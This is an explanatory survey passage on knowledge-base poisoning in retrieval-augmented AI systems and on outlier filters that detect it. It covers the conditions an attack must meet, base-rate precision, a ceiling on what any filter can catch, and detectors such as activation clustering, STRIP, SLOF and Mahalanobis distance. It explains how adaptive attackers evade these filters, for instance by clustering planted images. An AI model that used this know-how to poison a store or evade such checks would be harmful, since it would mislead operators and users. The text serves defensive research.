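# Filtering poisoned images and harmful queries in retrieval-augmented AI systems

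## How retrieval systems are poisoned and how a filter is scored

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a model fetches relevant entries from a store and reads them before it answers a question. The store, or knowledge base, can hold encyclopedia pages, product photographs, scanned documents or any other material the operator wants the model to draw on. The operator can update the information the system uses by editing the store, without retraining the model. This also means that anyone who can add an entry has some influence over the answers.

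A poisoned entry is an item that someone places in the knowledge base to change the system's answers. Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) introduced the attack for text in *PoisonedRAG*. They planted five texts per question among 2,681,468 clean ones, and the system gave their chosen answer to 97% of the targeted questions, a share called the attack success rate (ASR). Getting texts into a knowledge base is often easy. An attacker can edit Wikipedia pages or put up a website that the operator later collects, and an insider can write directly to a company's private knowledge base. *PoisonedRAG* cites a conservative estimate that attackers could maliciously edit 6.5% of Wikipedia documents.

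Operators can respond with filters, which flag suspicious entries or queries so that the system can drop them. Many are outlier filters, which remove items whose embeddings (the numerical vectors the system uses to find things) are unusually far from normal ones or arranged unusually among them. These filters catch almost all injections of some kinds and very few of others, partly because of how retrieval works and partly because of elementary probability.

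### One query through a multimodal pipeline

Take a system whose knowledge base holds photographs with captions, and a user who asks how many arches a certain bridge has.

An encoder first turns the question into an embedding, a vector of many numbers, and gives similar content nearby vectors. Systems that handle both images and text usually use CLIP or a related model, whose two encoders place pictures and sentences in the same space. The system has encoded all its entries in advance. For an image-text pair, *DSPrompt* (Liu, Lai and colleagues, 2026) encodes the picture and the text separately, adds the two vectors and rescales the sum to length one.

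Next the system compares the question's vector u with every entry's vector v by cosine similarity:

sim(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The value is 1 when the two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. The system sorts the entries by this value and keeps the top k, where k is small. It passes these entries and the question to a vision-language model (VLM), which takes images and text as input and answers in text. If the bridge photograph is in the top k, the VLM counts the arches.

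*Vis-Poison* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a common variant of image retrieval in which a model captions each image when it enters the store, and the retriever compares the question only with the captions. The VLM still receives the image when it generates an answer, but the pixels don't directly affect the ranking. An outlier filter that works on the stored vectors of such a system therefore examines only the captions and can't detect anything they leave out.

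At no point does this pipeline test whether an entry is true. Cosine similarity rewards being about the right subject.

### The two conditions

Zou and colleagues write the attack as an optimisation problem. The attacker tries to maximise the share of target questions that the model answers with the target answer, under the constraint that the model receives only the entries the retriever returns. The constraint leads to the retrieval condition, which requires the poisoned entry to be among the top k results for the target question. The objective leads to the generation condition, which requires the entry to steer the model to the target answer once it is in the prompt. Liu and colleagues apply the same two conditions to images and call them retrievability and inducibility.

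A poisoned text must both be retrieved and lead the model to the attacker's answer, and improving one can weaken the other. A text that repeats the question word for word will rank very high but give the model no information. Zou and colleagues also compare their method with an older attack that planted strings of meaningless characters. The retriever fetched those strings for many different questions, but they could not lead the model to a chosen answer. Conversely, a persuasive falsehood that ranks eleventh has no effect in a system that retrieves only the top ten texts (k = 10).

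In one of the undefended systems that Liu and colleagues attacked, a poisoned entry ranked first for every target question, but the attack succeeded on only 60% of them. Because retrieving a poisoned entry does not guarantee a successful attack, Liang and colleagues report three rates: how often the retriever returns the poisoned image, how often the image steers the model once the model has it, and how often both happen in the same run. Only the last is an attack success rate (ASR) for the whole system. A defence can lower it by preventing either the retrieval or the steering.

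Zou and colleagues test the generation condition with the poisoned text as the only context, reasoning that a text that misleads the model alone will probably also do so alongside other texts. This test is slightly stricter than necessary, because several entries could in principle mislead a model together even if each looks harmless by itself. A filter that judges entries one at a time would have trouble catching them.

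The retrieval condition also affects what a filter can observe. To reach the top k, a poisoned entry needs an embedding close to the question's, which places it near the honest entries that answer the question. It may land even closer to the question than any honest entry does, which is itself unusual. The part of the entry that steers the answer need not leave much trace in the embedding.

A trigger is a word, phrase or visual feature in a query that activates planted content, which stays dormant under ordinary questions. A watermark image is planted in a collection by the data owner to check whether someone's system has used that collection. The owner later asks the system a question, called the probe query, and the answer can reveal the use. The owner's purpose is defensive, but the image has to meet the same two conditions as a poisoned entry, and a filter can judge it only from the image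 itself.

### Where a filter can stand

A filter can work at four points along this route: on items entering the store, on the incoming query, on the retrieved set, and on the finished answer.

A filter that screens items as they enter the collection checks each one once, before any query arrives. It can compare a new item with the whole collection, but it has no information about which question the item targets. A filter on the query may detect a harmful request or a trigger, but when an ordinary user asks an ordinary question that an attacker anticipated, the query contains no sign of the attack.

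A filter on the retrieved set has more information to use, since it has both the question and the k entries and can test whether they fit one another. Every entry in that set has already met the first condition, so the filter must find those that would also meet the second. This adds work to every query. Liu and colleagues object to query-time checks for this reason, since the work grows with traffic and with the size of the store. A filter on the answer comes last and is closest to the harm. It can, for instance, compare the answer with one that the model gives when a suspect entry is missing.

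Research is spread unevenly across these positions. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sorts 135 works published up to April 2026 by the stage at which each one acts. Its stages differ a little from the four places above, and the last concerns confidentiality. Of the 64 attack papers, 42 begin by planting content in the store, while four of the 56 defence papers act at that stage. Two of those four deal with the provenance of entries and two trace a bad answer back to the passages responsible, so none screens incoming items for odd embeddings. Another 33 defences work during or after retrieval.

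Nouyep, Salva and Puys (2026), in *A Security Meta-Model for Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems*, found a similar imbalance in a smaller collection of 43 publications, with 31 papers on attacks and 9 on defence. They add that many of the countermeasures come from attack papers, which treat defence as a secondary topic, and that attackers have already bypassed several. They also identify two trust boundaries, one where outside documents enter the system and one where retrieved passages join the model's prompt. Filters on incoming documents guard the first, and filters on the retrieved set guard the second.

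### Hits, false alarms and the base rate

Two numbers describe a filter's performance at a given setting. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of planted items that the filter flags. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of normal items that it flags. Either number means little without the other, because a filter that flags everything has a TPR of 100%. The neighbouring field of backdoor detection aims to tell whether someone has tampered with a trained model. Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024) complain in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* that researchers in that field test almost all defences only on tampered models and report no FPR for clean ones.

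When poisoned entries are rare, even a filter with a high TPR and a low FPR can be wrong about most of the entries it flags. Suppose a knowledge base has 100,000 entries, of which 10 are poisoned, and a filter has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 1%. The filter catches 9 of the 10 poisoned entries but also flags about 1,000 of the 99,990 normal ones, so only about 0.9% of the entries it flags are poisoned.

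The general formula, which Abbasi, Núñez V. and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, use for a related kind of detector, gives the precision (the share of flags that are right) for any share π of planted items:

precision = π · TPR / (π · TPR + (1 − π) · FPR)

With π at 1 in 10,000, raising the TPR to 100% would lift the precision only from 0.9% to 1.0%. Cutting the FPR helps much more, but it would have to fall from 1% to about 0.009% for half the flags to be correct. The share of poisoned texts can also be much lower than 1 in 10,000. In the experiment by Zou and colleagues, an attacker with a single target question would plant about two texts per million. A filter with a 1% FPR would flag some 26,800 clean texts there and at most five poisoned ones.

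Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, made this argument for computer networks. He imagined a site with a million log records a day, 20 of which belonged to real intrusions. A detector that caught every intrusion would still need an FPR of 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. If the share of real alarms were much lower, he expected staff to learn to ignore them.

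How much the low precision matters depends on what happens to flagged images. If a person must review them all, the reviewer in the example inspects about 112 images for each poisoned one found. If the system deletes them automatically, the operator loses 1% of the store and removes nine tenths of the poison, which may be acceptable for a collection of stock photographs but not for an archive of medical scans. Missed entries also matter, because an attacker who plants five texts against a filter with a 90% TPR has a 41% chance of getting at least one past it, if the filter's misses are independent.

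Test sets tend to hide this. Abbasi and colleagues audited eleven evaluations of detectors that check AI agents' tool calls for signs of hijacking. Attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test samples, and no evaluation varied the share. They then tested a detector with an AUROC of 0.879. (The AUROC is the probability that a random attack gets a higher suspicion score than a random normal case, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.) When attacks made up 2% of sessions, its precision was 0.076, or about twelve false alerts for each true one. Changing only the harmless cases moved the precision between 0.039 and 0.117, so an FPR measured on easy normal items is a poor guide to the FPR in a store full of difficult ones. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) recommends reporting precision and recall (another name for the TPR), and discussing false positives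 against the number of normal cases, so that readers can work out the workload. It also warns that precision is misleading if the test set has too many attacks.

### A ceiling on what any filter can do

The base rate concerns how useful a given TPR and FPR are. A separate limit governs which pairs are possible at all.

Let P be the distribution of normal embeddings and Q the distribution of poisoned ones. Any filter that judges items by their embeddings amounts to a region A of the embedding space: it flags whatever falls inside. Its FPR is P(A), the probability that a normal item lands in A, and its TPR is Q(A). The total variation distance TV(P, Q) is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same region. It is 0 when they are identical and 1 when they do not overlap. Hence

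TPR − FPR = Q(A) − P(A) ≤ TV(P, Q)

This completes the proof, because A is one region and the distance is the maximum over all regions. The example filter, which catches 90% of the poison at a 1% FPR, can exist only if the distance is at least 0.89. If an attacker reduces the distance to 0.05, no filter on those embeddings can catch more than 6% of the poison at a 1% FPR. *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023), which is about telling machine-written text from human text, gives a similar bound for the AUROC. It is at most ½ + TV − TV²/2, where TV is the distance, so a distance of 0.1 limits the AUROC to 0.595.

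A filter reaches the ceiling by flagging the points where poisoned items are denser than normal ones, but a defender rarely knows where those points are. An outlier filter guesses that they are the points where normal items are scarce. This guess is exactly right in the case that the same paper constructs to show that its bound is tight. In that case, the only detectable part of the foreign material lies where normal material never occurs, and a detector that scores each item by how improbable it would be as a normal one does as well as any detector could. But poisoned entries could also sit in a tight clump in the middle of a crowded region. The total variation distance would then be close to 1, yet a filter that measures distance from the crowd would miss every one of them. An outlier filter can therefore fail because the embeddings don't distinguish poisoned items from normal ones, or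 because they differ in a way that the filter doesn't measure.

Pichler and colleagues prove how bad the second kind of failure can get when training data is backdoored. They consider a detector built with full knowledge of the normal distribution and none of the attack. If the number of possible data items is infinite, some combination of normal data and attack always exists on which the detector does no better than chance, even if the two distributions must be at a total variation distance just short of 1. They conclude that detection requires some assumption about the attack, not that it is hopeless, since many detectors work in particular cases.

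The ceiling applies to one item at a time, and it rises when a filter can judge a batch from a single source. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) gives a lower bound of 1 − 2·exp(−nδ²/2) on the distance between batches of n independent samples that each differ by a distance δ. With δ = 0.1 and a thousand items, the bound is 0.99. The batch distance also cannot exceed n times the single-item distance, by an inequality in Pichler and colleagues, so ten uploads with δ = 0.01 reach 0.1 at most. If an attacker needs only five entries, the defender has very little to pool and must first know which entries belong together.

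### What the choice of representation does

Encoding images cannot increase the total variation distance between the two distributions. For any region A of the embedding space, the raw images that the encoder maps into A form a region of image space with the same probability as A under each distribution. Any difference between the embedding distributions therefore already exists between the raw image distributions, so a filter on embeddings has no more information to use than the raw images contain.

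It can have a great deal less. An encoder trained to match pictures with captions has good reason to discard fine texture, and if the planted material differs from normal material only in its texture, the raw distance may be near 1 and the embedded distance near 0. (This does not make raw pixels the better place to filter in practice. The inequality concerns what an ideal detector could do, and nobody can estimate the distribution of all normal images pixel by pixel.)

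The bound above therefore always applies to one representation of an item, not to the item itself. Pichler and colleagues give a small example with two classes of points in a plane. The detector checks the points along one fixed direction, using a standard statistical test of whether the values still follow the usual pattern. The attacker, who knows this direction, flips the labels of half the 150 points and shifts them so that the values along it keep the same distribution. The test detects no change (p = 0.24), although the altered points change what a classifier learns. The example's parameters imply that the clean and altered points are about seven standard deviations apart along the perpendicular direction, so almost any test would separate them there, but the detector doesn't check that direction.

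Checks in running systems can also miss failures. *Blind to What They Can Fix* (Cao, Deng and Kersting, 2026) studied programs written by AI agents, which also wrote the checks meant to detect the programs' failures. In four of five task domains, the checks missed at least half of the failures. The programs' logs contained evidence of these failures in relations between variables that the checks did not cover. Adding checks on 32 more relations, without changing the programs, eliminated most of the misses, even when the relations were picked at random.

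For RAG, the practical difficulty is that an attacker may also know the representation. An adaptive attacker knows the filter and designs the injection to pass it, and so will try to bring Q as close to P in the filter's representation as the two conditions allow. Xu and colleagues report that attacks on the store increasingly use fluent entries that fit the surrounding collection, while many defences still assume that poison looks abnormal and few have been tested against an attacker who knew about them. They recommend basing defences on an entry's provenance, its behaviour across many queries, or how much it changes the answer. Provenance could, for example, expose a forged image that is indistinguishable from its neighbours in CLIP space if it is the only one in the store that arrived last night from an unknown account.

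## Outlier detectors for poisoned training images

Outlier filters for images come from research on training data, most of it published before 2023 and concerned with image classifiers. A classifier learns from thousands of labelled examples to sort pictures into a fixed set of classes. If an attacker adds altered examples to the training set, the model may learn a backdoor, which means it classifies ordinary pictures correctly but assigns any picture with a certain trigger to a class the attacker chose. For example, it might classify a stop sign with a sticker on it as a speed limit sign. This poisoning changes the model, whereas a poisoned entry in a knowledge base does not, and has an effect only when the retriever fetches it.

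One obvious check is to look for training images that don't resemble the rest. Boler, Dale and Christopher (2022), in *Trusted Data Anomaly Detection (TaDA) in Ground Truth Image Data*, studied anomaly detection in ground-truth data, the labelled images that developers treat as correct. An anomaly detector has to learn what normal data looks like, and the defender may have only the suspect data to train it on. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, note that an earlier outlier-based defence became much less effective without a trusted set of clean examples. If at least 30% of the data was poisoned, an attacker could even exploit the defence to do more damage.

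### Clustering what a classifier has learned

Activation clustering, the method that Chen and colleagues proposed, needs no trusted data. It measures how a network represents each training image just before it decides on a class:

1. The defender trains a classifier on the suspect data, poison included.
2. The defender runs every training image through the classifier and records the activations of the last hidden layer, which form a long vector.
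3. The defender groups the vectors by class and compresses each one to ten numbers.
4. Within each class, a standard algorithm called k-means splits the vectors into two clusters.
5. The defender decides whether one of the two clusters is poison.

The method works because the network classifies both real speed-limit signs and doctored stop signs as speed limits, but from different features. It recognizes a real speed-limit sign by its usual features and a doctored stop sign by the combination of a stop sign and a sticker. Because the network must still distinguish ordinary stop signs from speed-limit signs, it represents doctored stop signs and real speed-limit signs differently internally.

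Chen and colleagues tested the method on MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, with 10% of each class poisoned. Clustering the activations separated poisoned from clean images with 99.97% accuracy. When they clustered the raw pixels instead, accuracy fell to 58.6%, and the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell from 99.96% to 15.8%. The activations represent the information in the pixels in a form that lets a simple algorithm find the poisoned images.

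The last step is difficult because k-means returns two clusters whether or not there is any poison. The most reliable test was to retrain the classifier without the suspect cluster and have it classify the removed images. If it mostly disagrees with their labels, the cluster is probably poison. A simpler test, which needs no retraining, compares the sizes of the clusters, since clean classes tend to split into roughly equal halves. But two clean classes split 70/30, and so did a class of warning signs in which 30% of the images were poisoned. Another test without retraining uses the silhouette score, which measures how well two clusters fit the data. The score was at most 0.11 for clean classes, but two of the ten poisoned classes scored only 0.09 and 0.10.

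Later work found more cases in which the clusters fail to separate. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) notes that poisoned and clean images are hard to tell apart in feature space when the trigger is subtle, such as a single altered pixel. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) applied activation clustering to triggers that work on unpoisoned models. The silhouette scores of sets with and without triggered images overlapped, and many clean sets looked more suspicious than the contaminated ones. We would expect this from the explanation above, since those models never learned the trigger from mislabelled examples.

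### Disturbing an image and watching the prediction

Two other early methods examine a single input while the model is running. Both alter the image and measure how the classifier's prediction responds, but they look for opposite responses.

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *STRIP*, start from the fact that a good trigger works on any image. Their defender takes the incoming image, blends it with each of N clean images (100 in most tests) and passes the blends to the classifier. Blending a clean 8 with a 3 or a 5 should confuse the classifier. If the 8 has a trigger, the classifier keeps giving the attacker's class with great confidence. The score is the average entropy of the predictions:

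H = −(1/N) Σₙ Σᵢ yₙᵢ log₂ yₙᵢ

where yₙᵢ is the probability that the classifier gives to class i for blend n. A prediction split evenly between two classes has an entropy of 1, and a 99-to-1 split has an entropy of about 0.08. A low score means that the image probably contains a trigger. Gao and colleagues describe this as measuring how much the predicted class varies between blends, but the formula averages the classifier's uncertainty about each blend separately. A classifier that confidently called one blend a 3 and the next a 5 would also get a low score.

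The defender sets the threshold from clean images alone. On CIFAR-10, a set of tiny colour photographs in ten classes, clean images had a mean score of 0.97 and a standard deviation of 0.30 on a model backdoored with one trigger. Allowing a false positive rate (FPR) of 1% put the threshold at 0.28, and none of the 2,000 triggered images scored above 0.00000001. At the same FPR, STRIP caught every triggered image in four of five combinations of dataset and trigger, and missed 1.85% of them in the fifth.

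These results depend on a trigger that works regardless of the rest of the image. Gao and colleagues also tried one that works only on images from certain classes. The scores of clean and triggered images still had different distributions, but a defender with no triggered examples couldn't use the difference to set a threshold, and they list this kind of trigger as an unsolved problem. They also tested an adaptive attack that trains the model to give random answers to blends of triggered images. This made the two sets of scores similar, and the backdoor still worked 99.95% of the time. However, a defender could detect the attack from the scores of clean images, which rose above 3 and no longer followed a bell curve.

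Feature squeezing looks for predictions that change too easily. Xu, Evans and Qi (2017), in *Feature Squeezing*, designed it against adversarial examples, which are images that someone has altered very slightly to make an untampered model misclassify them. The defender removes fine detail from the image, either by reducing the number of colour levels or by smoothing neighbouring pixels. With only black and white left, for example, a pixel that an attacker has brightened from 0.1 to 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1 rounds back to 0. The classifier then predicts a class for the original image x and for the squeezed version x′, and the score is the total difference between the two lists of class probabilities:

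score = Σᵢ |gᵢ(x) − gᵢ(x′)|

The score ranges from 0, when the predictions are identical, to 2, when the classifier is certain of a different class each time. The defender can try several squeezers, take the highest score and flag the image if that score exceeds a threshold that about 5% of clean images exceed. The best combinations detected 98% of successful adversarial examples on MNIST, 85% on CIFAR-10 and 86% on ImageNet, a large set of photographs. These are averages, and detection varied widely by attack. On CIFAR-10, the method caught every example from some attacks but only 21% from one of the simplest.

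Feature squeezing assumes that the manipulation is fragile and the real content is not. A sticker on a stop sign survives smoothing well, so STRIP and feature squeezing suit different attacks. Xu, Evans and Qi also doubted that statistical outlier tests could find adversarial examples at all. They observed that one such test, which estimated the density of normal images around an input, could catch only examples far from the normal ones.

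### Local density in CLIP's training data

The best results for outlier filters on images come from a more recent study of CLIP, *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (Huang, Erfani and colleagues, 2025), which found that general-purpose outlier detectors work very well. CLIP learns from image-caption pairs, usually collected from the web, by pulling matching images and captions together in the embedding space and pushing others apart. The data has no classes to sort it by. Poisoning 0.01% of the pairs can be enough for an attack, whereas attacks on ordinary classifiers generally require 1% to 10%.

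The simplest one measures the distance from an image's embedding to its k-th nearest neighbour, written k-dist. The trouble with a plain distance is that some honest subjects are naturally more spread out than others. The simplified local outlier factor (SLOF) corrects for this by comparing an item's k-dist with those of its neighbours:

SLOF(q) = (1/k) Σ k-dist(q) / k-dist(o), summed over the k nearest neighbours o of q

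A score near 1 means q lies in a region about as crowded as its neighbours' regions, and a much higher score means q is more isolated than they are.

Suppose embeddings are points on a line and k = 2. Four photographs of coffee mugs are close together, four landscapes are further apart, and a planted image is near the mugs.

| Image | Position | Distance to second neighbour | SLOF |
|---|---|---|---|
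| Inner mugs | 1, 2 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Outer mugs | 0, 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Planted image | 8 | 6 | 4.5 |
| Inner landscapes | 110, 120 | 10 | 0.75 |
| Outer landscapes | 100, 130 | 20 | 2 |

The planted image's two nearest neighbours are the mugs at 3 and 2, whose own distances are 2 and 1, so its score is ½ × (6/2 + 6/1) = 4.5. Plain distance would rank all four landscapes as more suspicious than the planted image, whereas SLOF ranks the planted image first.

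If the attacker adds two more images at 8.1 and 8.2, the three planted images become one another's nearest neighbours, and their scores fall to 1.5, 0.5 and 1.5, below those of the outer mugs. A local density test can therefore miss a tight cluster of planted images.

Huang and colleagues largely avoid this by scoring each image within a random batch instead of against the whole dataset. They train a CLIP model on the suspect data, draw batches of 2,048 pairs, and compare each image with the other images and the captions in its batch, with k = 16. If 0.01% of the data is poisoned, a batch contains 0.2 poisoned pairs on average, so a poisoned image is usually the only one in its batch and its neighbours are clean items some distance away. When 10% of the data was poisoned, about 205 pairs per batch, the AUROC of SLOF fell to 0.63, and raising k to 256 brought it back to 0.9999. Crowding of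 poisoned pairs within a batch can't fully explain the drop, because at 5% (about 100 poisoned pairs per batch) the AUROC with k = 16 was still 0.9987. Huang and colleagues also observe that the poisoned images gather in a less dense region than the clean images do.

They tested two other scores. Dimensionality-aware outlier detection (DAO) raises each ratio in the SLOF formula to the power of the estimated number of dimensions in which the data spreads out around the neighbour. This turns a ratio of distances into something closer to a ratio of densities, but the results were nearly the same as for SLOF. The other score was the dimension estimate alone. Its AUROC was 0.993 when 0.01% of the data was poisoned. When 1% was poisoned, its AUROC fell to 0.003, which means that it ranked almost every planted image as more normal than the clean ones. A defender who doesn't know how much of the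 data is poisoned therefore can't tell which end of the ranking to remove.

The experiments used 2.3 million image-caption pairs from CC3M, a web collection, and ten attacks that poisoned between 0.01% and 0.1% of the pairs. With a ResNet-50 image encoder, an older type of network, SLOF had an AUROC between 0.971 and 0.9996 on every attack. Huang and colleagues also report the false positive rate at a true positive rate of 95% for nine of the attacks. It was at most 0.3% for seven and 4.4% for an attack that used several triggers for different targets. It was highest, at 11.2%, for an attack that put the trigger only on images whose captions already named the target, so that image and caption matched.

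Detection was weaker with a vision transformer, a newer type of encoder. SLOF's FPR at the same TPR rose to 23% for a small patch trigger and 79% for the attack with matching captions, although that attack succeeded only 19% of the time on this encoder. Plain k-dist did better than SLOF on several triggers. Huang and colleagues suggest cleaning the data with a ResNet-50 model and then training any encoder the developer wants.

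Even the good results include many false alarms. The patch attack on the ResNet-50 model poisoned about 230 of the 2.3 million pairs. At a TPR of 95% and an FPR of 0.25%, the filter flags about 219 of them along with some 5,750 clean pairs, so fewer than 4% of the flagged pairs are poisoned. This matters little for training data, because the developer can discard the flagged pairs. Huang and colleagues removed the 10% of pairs with the highest DAO scores and trained a new model on the rest. The attack success rate (ASR) of the patch trigger fell from 100% to 0%, while accuracy on ordinary images fell from 17.0% to 16.2%. The ASR fell below 1% for seven of the nine attacks. Robust training methods such as RoCLIP instead leave the poisoned pairs in the data and try to limit what the model learns from them.

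Many of the clean pairs with high scores were useless anyway, such as placeholders for images that were no longer available. The high-ranked pairs also included 798 similar pictures of a birthday cake, all with the same caption. The ResNet-50 model had apparently learned these as a trigger without anyone planting them. A pattern recovered from them made this model misclassify 92% of test images. The cakes form a large group in the full dataset, but a batch of 2,048 contains fewer than one on average, so they look isolated.

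Scoring all of CC3M took 15 minutes on four Nvidia A100 processors, compared with 4.1 and 11.2 hours for two older methods designed for classifiers. This excludes training the CLIP model that produces the embeddings, which takes about 100 processor-hours. Training a clean replacement takes about another 100.

### What carries over to a knowledge base

The detectors above rely on conditions that a knowledge base often doesn't meet. Activation clustering needs class labels, both to group the images and to test whether a retrained classifier disagrees with those labels. Entries in a knowledge base usually have captions at most. An operator could group them by subject instead, but a planted photograph of a bridge belongs with the other bridges, so it has no wrong label to detect.

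A bigger obstacle is that activation clustering and the method of Huang and colleagues both use a model trained on the poisoned data. That training repeatedly pairs the same trigger with captions about the attacker's target, so CLIP learns to embed images with the trigger apart from other images, which makes them outliers. An operator who builds a store with a ready-made encoder never trains it on the entries, so the encoder has not learned to associate a small patch with anything in particular. An image with the patch will therefore probably have about the same embedding as it would without it.

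*CLIP-Inspector* (2026) describes a similar gap in backdoor detection. Detectors that examine the encoder assume that an attacker has poisoned its training data, making its embeddings abnormal. They have little to detect if the attacker changes only the learned prompts that represent the classes, because the image embeddings then stay almost the same. *When Modalities Fail to Tango* (2026) lets the defender use pretrained image and text encoders, which is closer to an operator's position, but the defender must still find a set of training pairs that share a visual trigger and have captions built from template sentences.

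An operator could train a CLIP model on the store just to screen it. Apart from the cost, the model might have nothing to learn from the planted images, because an attack on retrieval can be much smaller than the smallest attacks Huang and colleagues tried, which planted about 230 pairs. Liang and colleagues attacked systems that fetch only one image per question, so a single planted image can determine the answer if it ranks first.

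Activation clustering can't detect a single planted image because it has to find a group. A local density test should in principle find this case the easiest, since there are no other planted images near it. But the retrieval condition tends to place the planted image close to clean images of the same subject. A store that covers many subjects also has many isolated clean entries, so the only photograph of an obscure bridge may get a higher SLOF score than a forged picture of a famous one.

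Huang and colleagues tested an adaptive attack that interfered with CLIP's training to lower the SLOF scores of the poisoned images. It backfired, raising the AUROC from 0.9986 to 1. This result doesn't show how well a local density filter would protect a knowledge base that uses a public encoder, because an attacker there can adjust the image instead of the encoder until the image's embedding looks ordinary.

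STRIP doesn't transfer well either, because it looks for a trigger that overrides any image it is blended with, while a poisoned entry may need to affect only one question. Feature squeezing needs no labels, no model trained on the poison and no second planted image. An operator could compare an image's embedding, or the VLM's answer, before and after smoothing the image. This could expose an image that depends on delicate pixel changes, but it wouldn't detect a forged photograph whose visible content is false.

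False alarms can also do more harm in a knowledge base than in a training set. Removing 10% of CC3M barely affected the trained model, because a model learns general patterns from many similar examples. A knowledge base often has only one entry containing a particular fact, and if the filter removes that entry, the system can no longer look the fact up.

Some evidence from a text store suggests that density tests can fail in this setting. *Knowledge Base Poisoning Attacks and Defense for Policy-Aware LLM-RAG Framework* (2026) tested standard detectors on a store of rules, 24 of them poisoned. The local outlier factor, from which SLOF derives, detected none of the 24. DBSCAN, which groups points in dense regions and treats the rest as outliers, also detected none. The poisoned rules lay near the centre of the query embeddings, not in the sparse regions that these methods flag. K-means detected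 13, as did isolation forest, which flags points that a few random splits can separate from the rest.

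## Distance and cluster tests on poisoned text passages

Other embedding filters have done much better on text than the local outlier factor and DBSCAN. Some flag passages that lie in an unusual direction from the clean ones, and others flag passages that are suspiciously close to one another. Researchers test most of these filters on three public collections: Natural Questions (NQ), which has real search queries with answers in Wikipedia; HotpotQA, whose questions need facts from more than one Wikipedia article; and MS MARCO, which pairs search queries with web passages.

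### Distance relative to spread

The Mahalanobis distance measures how far a point is from the centre of a group, in units of the group's own spread. If each item is a single number, this is the number of standard deviations from the mean, |x − μ| / σ. If the items vary independently along two directions, the squares of the two terms add up:

D² = (a / σ₁)² + (b / σ₂)²

Here a and b are the point's distances from the mean along the two directions. The coordinates of an embedding usually vary together, so the defender first has to find directions along which the items vary independently. The covariance matrix Σ contains the necessary information, namely the variance of each coordinate and the extent to which each pair of coordinates rises and falls together. Multiplying by its inverse has the same effect as dividing by the variance along each independent direction, which gives the general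 formula:

D² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

Suppose embeddings had only two coordinates, and clean passages had a mean of (0, 0), a variance of 5 in each coordinate and a covariance of 4. The clean passages would form a long, narrow cloud, with a standard deviation of 3 along the rising diagonal and 1 along the falling diagonal.

| Passage | Embedding | Plain distance from the mean | D² |
|---|---|---|---|
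| A | (3, 3) | 4.24 | 18 / 9 = 2 |
| B | (2, −2) | 2.83 | 8 / 1 = 8 |

If the cloud follows a bell curve in both directions, 95% of clean passages have a D² below 5.99. A filter with this threshold keeps A and flags B, even though B is closer to the mean.

Xian, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *On the Vulnerability of Applying Retrieval-Augmented Generation within Knowledge-Intensive Application Domains*, used this distance to detect poisoned passages in medical question answering. Each poisoned passage was a copy of an expected question followed by the text the attacker wanted retrieved, such as a false diagnosis or someone's personal details. They tested 225 combinations of document collection, retriever, question set and planted content. Depending on the combination, the retriever ranked the poisoned passage first or second for 58% to 100% of the questions.

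The attack works because adding text to a question moves its embedding mostly sideways. If the question's embedding is q and the combined passage's embedding is q + w, the shift w is nearly perpendicular to q. The retrievers in the study rank passages by the inner product, which is cosine similarity without the division by the vectors' lengths:

q · (q + w) = q · q + q · w ≈ q · q

The poisoned passage therefore scores about as high as an exact copy of the question would, while clean passages score far lower. With Contriever, a general-purpose retriever, the five best clean passages from a set of medical textbooks were on average about 70° from the question, and their inner products with it were only 15% to 28% of q · q. A poisoned passage thus has a much larger component along the question's embedding than clean passages do. Xian and colleagues infer that it is also nearly perpendicular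 to the clean passages. Like passage B in the example, it may be no further from the centre than they are, but it lies in a direction in which they vary little.

Their filter needs an anchor set, which is a collection of clean passages related to the questions that the operator wants to protect. The defender calculates the mean and the covariance matrix S of the anchor embeddings. Because embeddings have hundreds of dimensions, S is often hard to invert reliably, so the defender blends it with a matrix that has the same variance in every direction:

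Σ_β = (1 − β) S + β (Tr(S) / d) I

Tr(S) / d is the average variance over the d dimensions, and β sets the strength of the blend. In the example above, the average variance is 5, so a β of 0.2 changes the variances along the diagonals from 9 and 1 to 8.2 and 1.8. This lowers B's D² from 8 to 4.4. A larger β brings the result closer to plain distance, which ignores direction. In the study, the detection rate was mostly 99% at a β of 0.001 to 0.01 and fell to 95–98% at 0.2.

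The filter flags any passage whose D² exceeds the 95th percentile of the anchor passages' scores. It detected more than 98% of the poisoned passages in the medical tests and more than 95% of those from *PoisonedRAG*. Xian and colleagues also tested a simpler filter that uses only the length of the embedding vector. This simpler filter detected less than half of the poisoned passages with MedCPT and SPECTER, two retrievers for biomedical and scientific text, but over 95% with Contriever. They suggest that Contriever gives longer texts longer vectors, so the simpler filter was probably responding to the number of words in the poisoned passages.

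The Mahalanobis results are among the best for any embedding filter, and the method scores each passage separately, so it doesn't depend on how many the attacker plants. But the test was favourable in some respects. The threshold fixes the false positive rate (FPR) at 5% for the anchor passages, but Xian and colleagues give no FPR for other clean passages. It could be higher, because the covariance matrix fits the anchor set better than it fits other passages. Even at 5%, an operator who screened all two million PubMed abstracts in the experiment would flag about 100,000 clean ones. The operator must also know in advance which questions need protection. And since the poisoned passages in the medical tests all began with a question, the tests didn't measure how well the filter detects a false passage that reads like an ordinary article.

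### Overlap near the question

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Safeguarding RAG Pipelines with GMTP*, plotted the embeddings of the most relevant clean and poisoned passages for 100 questions in two dimensions. They found the poisoned passages close to the questions, among the relevant clean ones, and concluded that a filter relying only on embeddings risks confusing the two.

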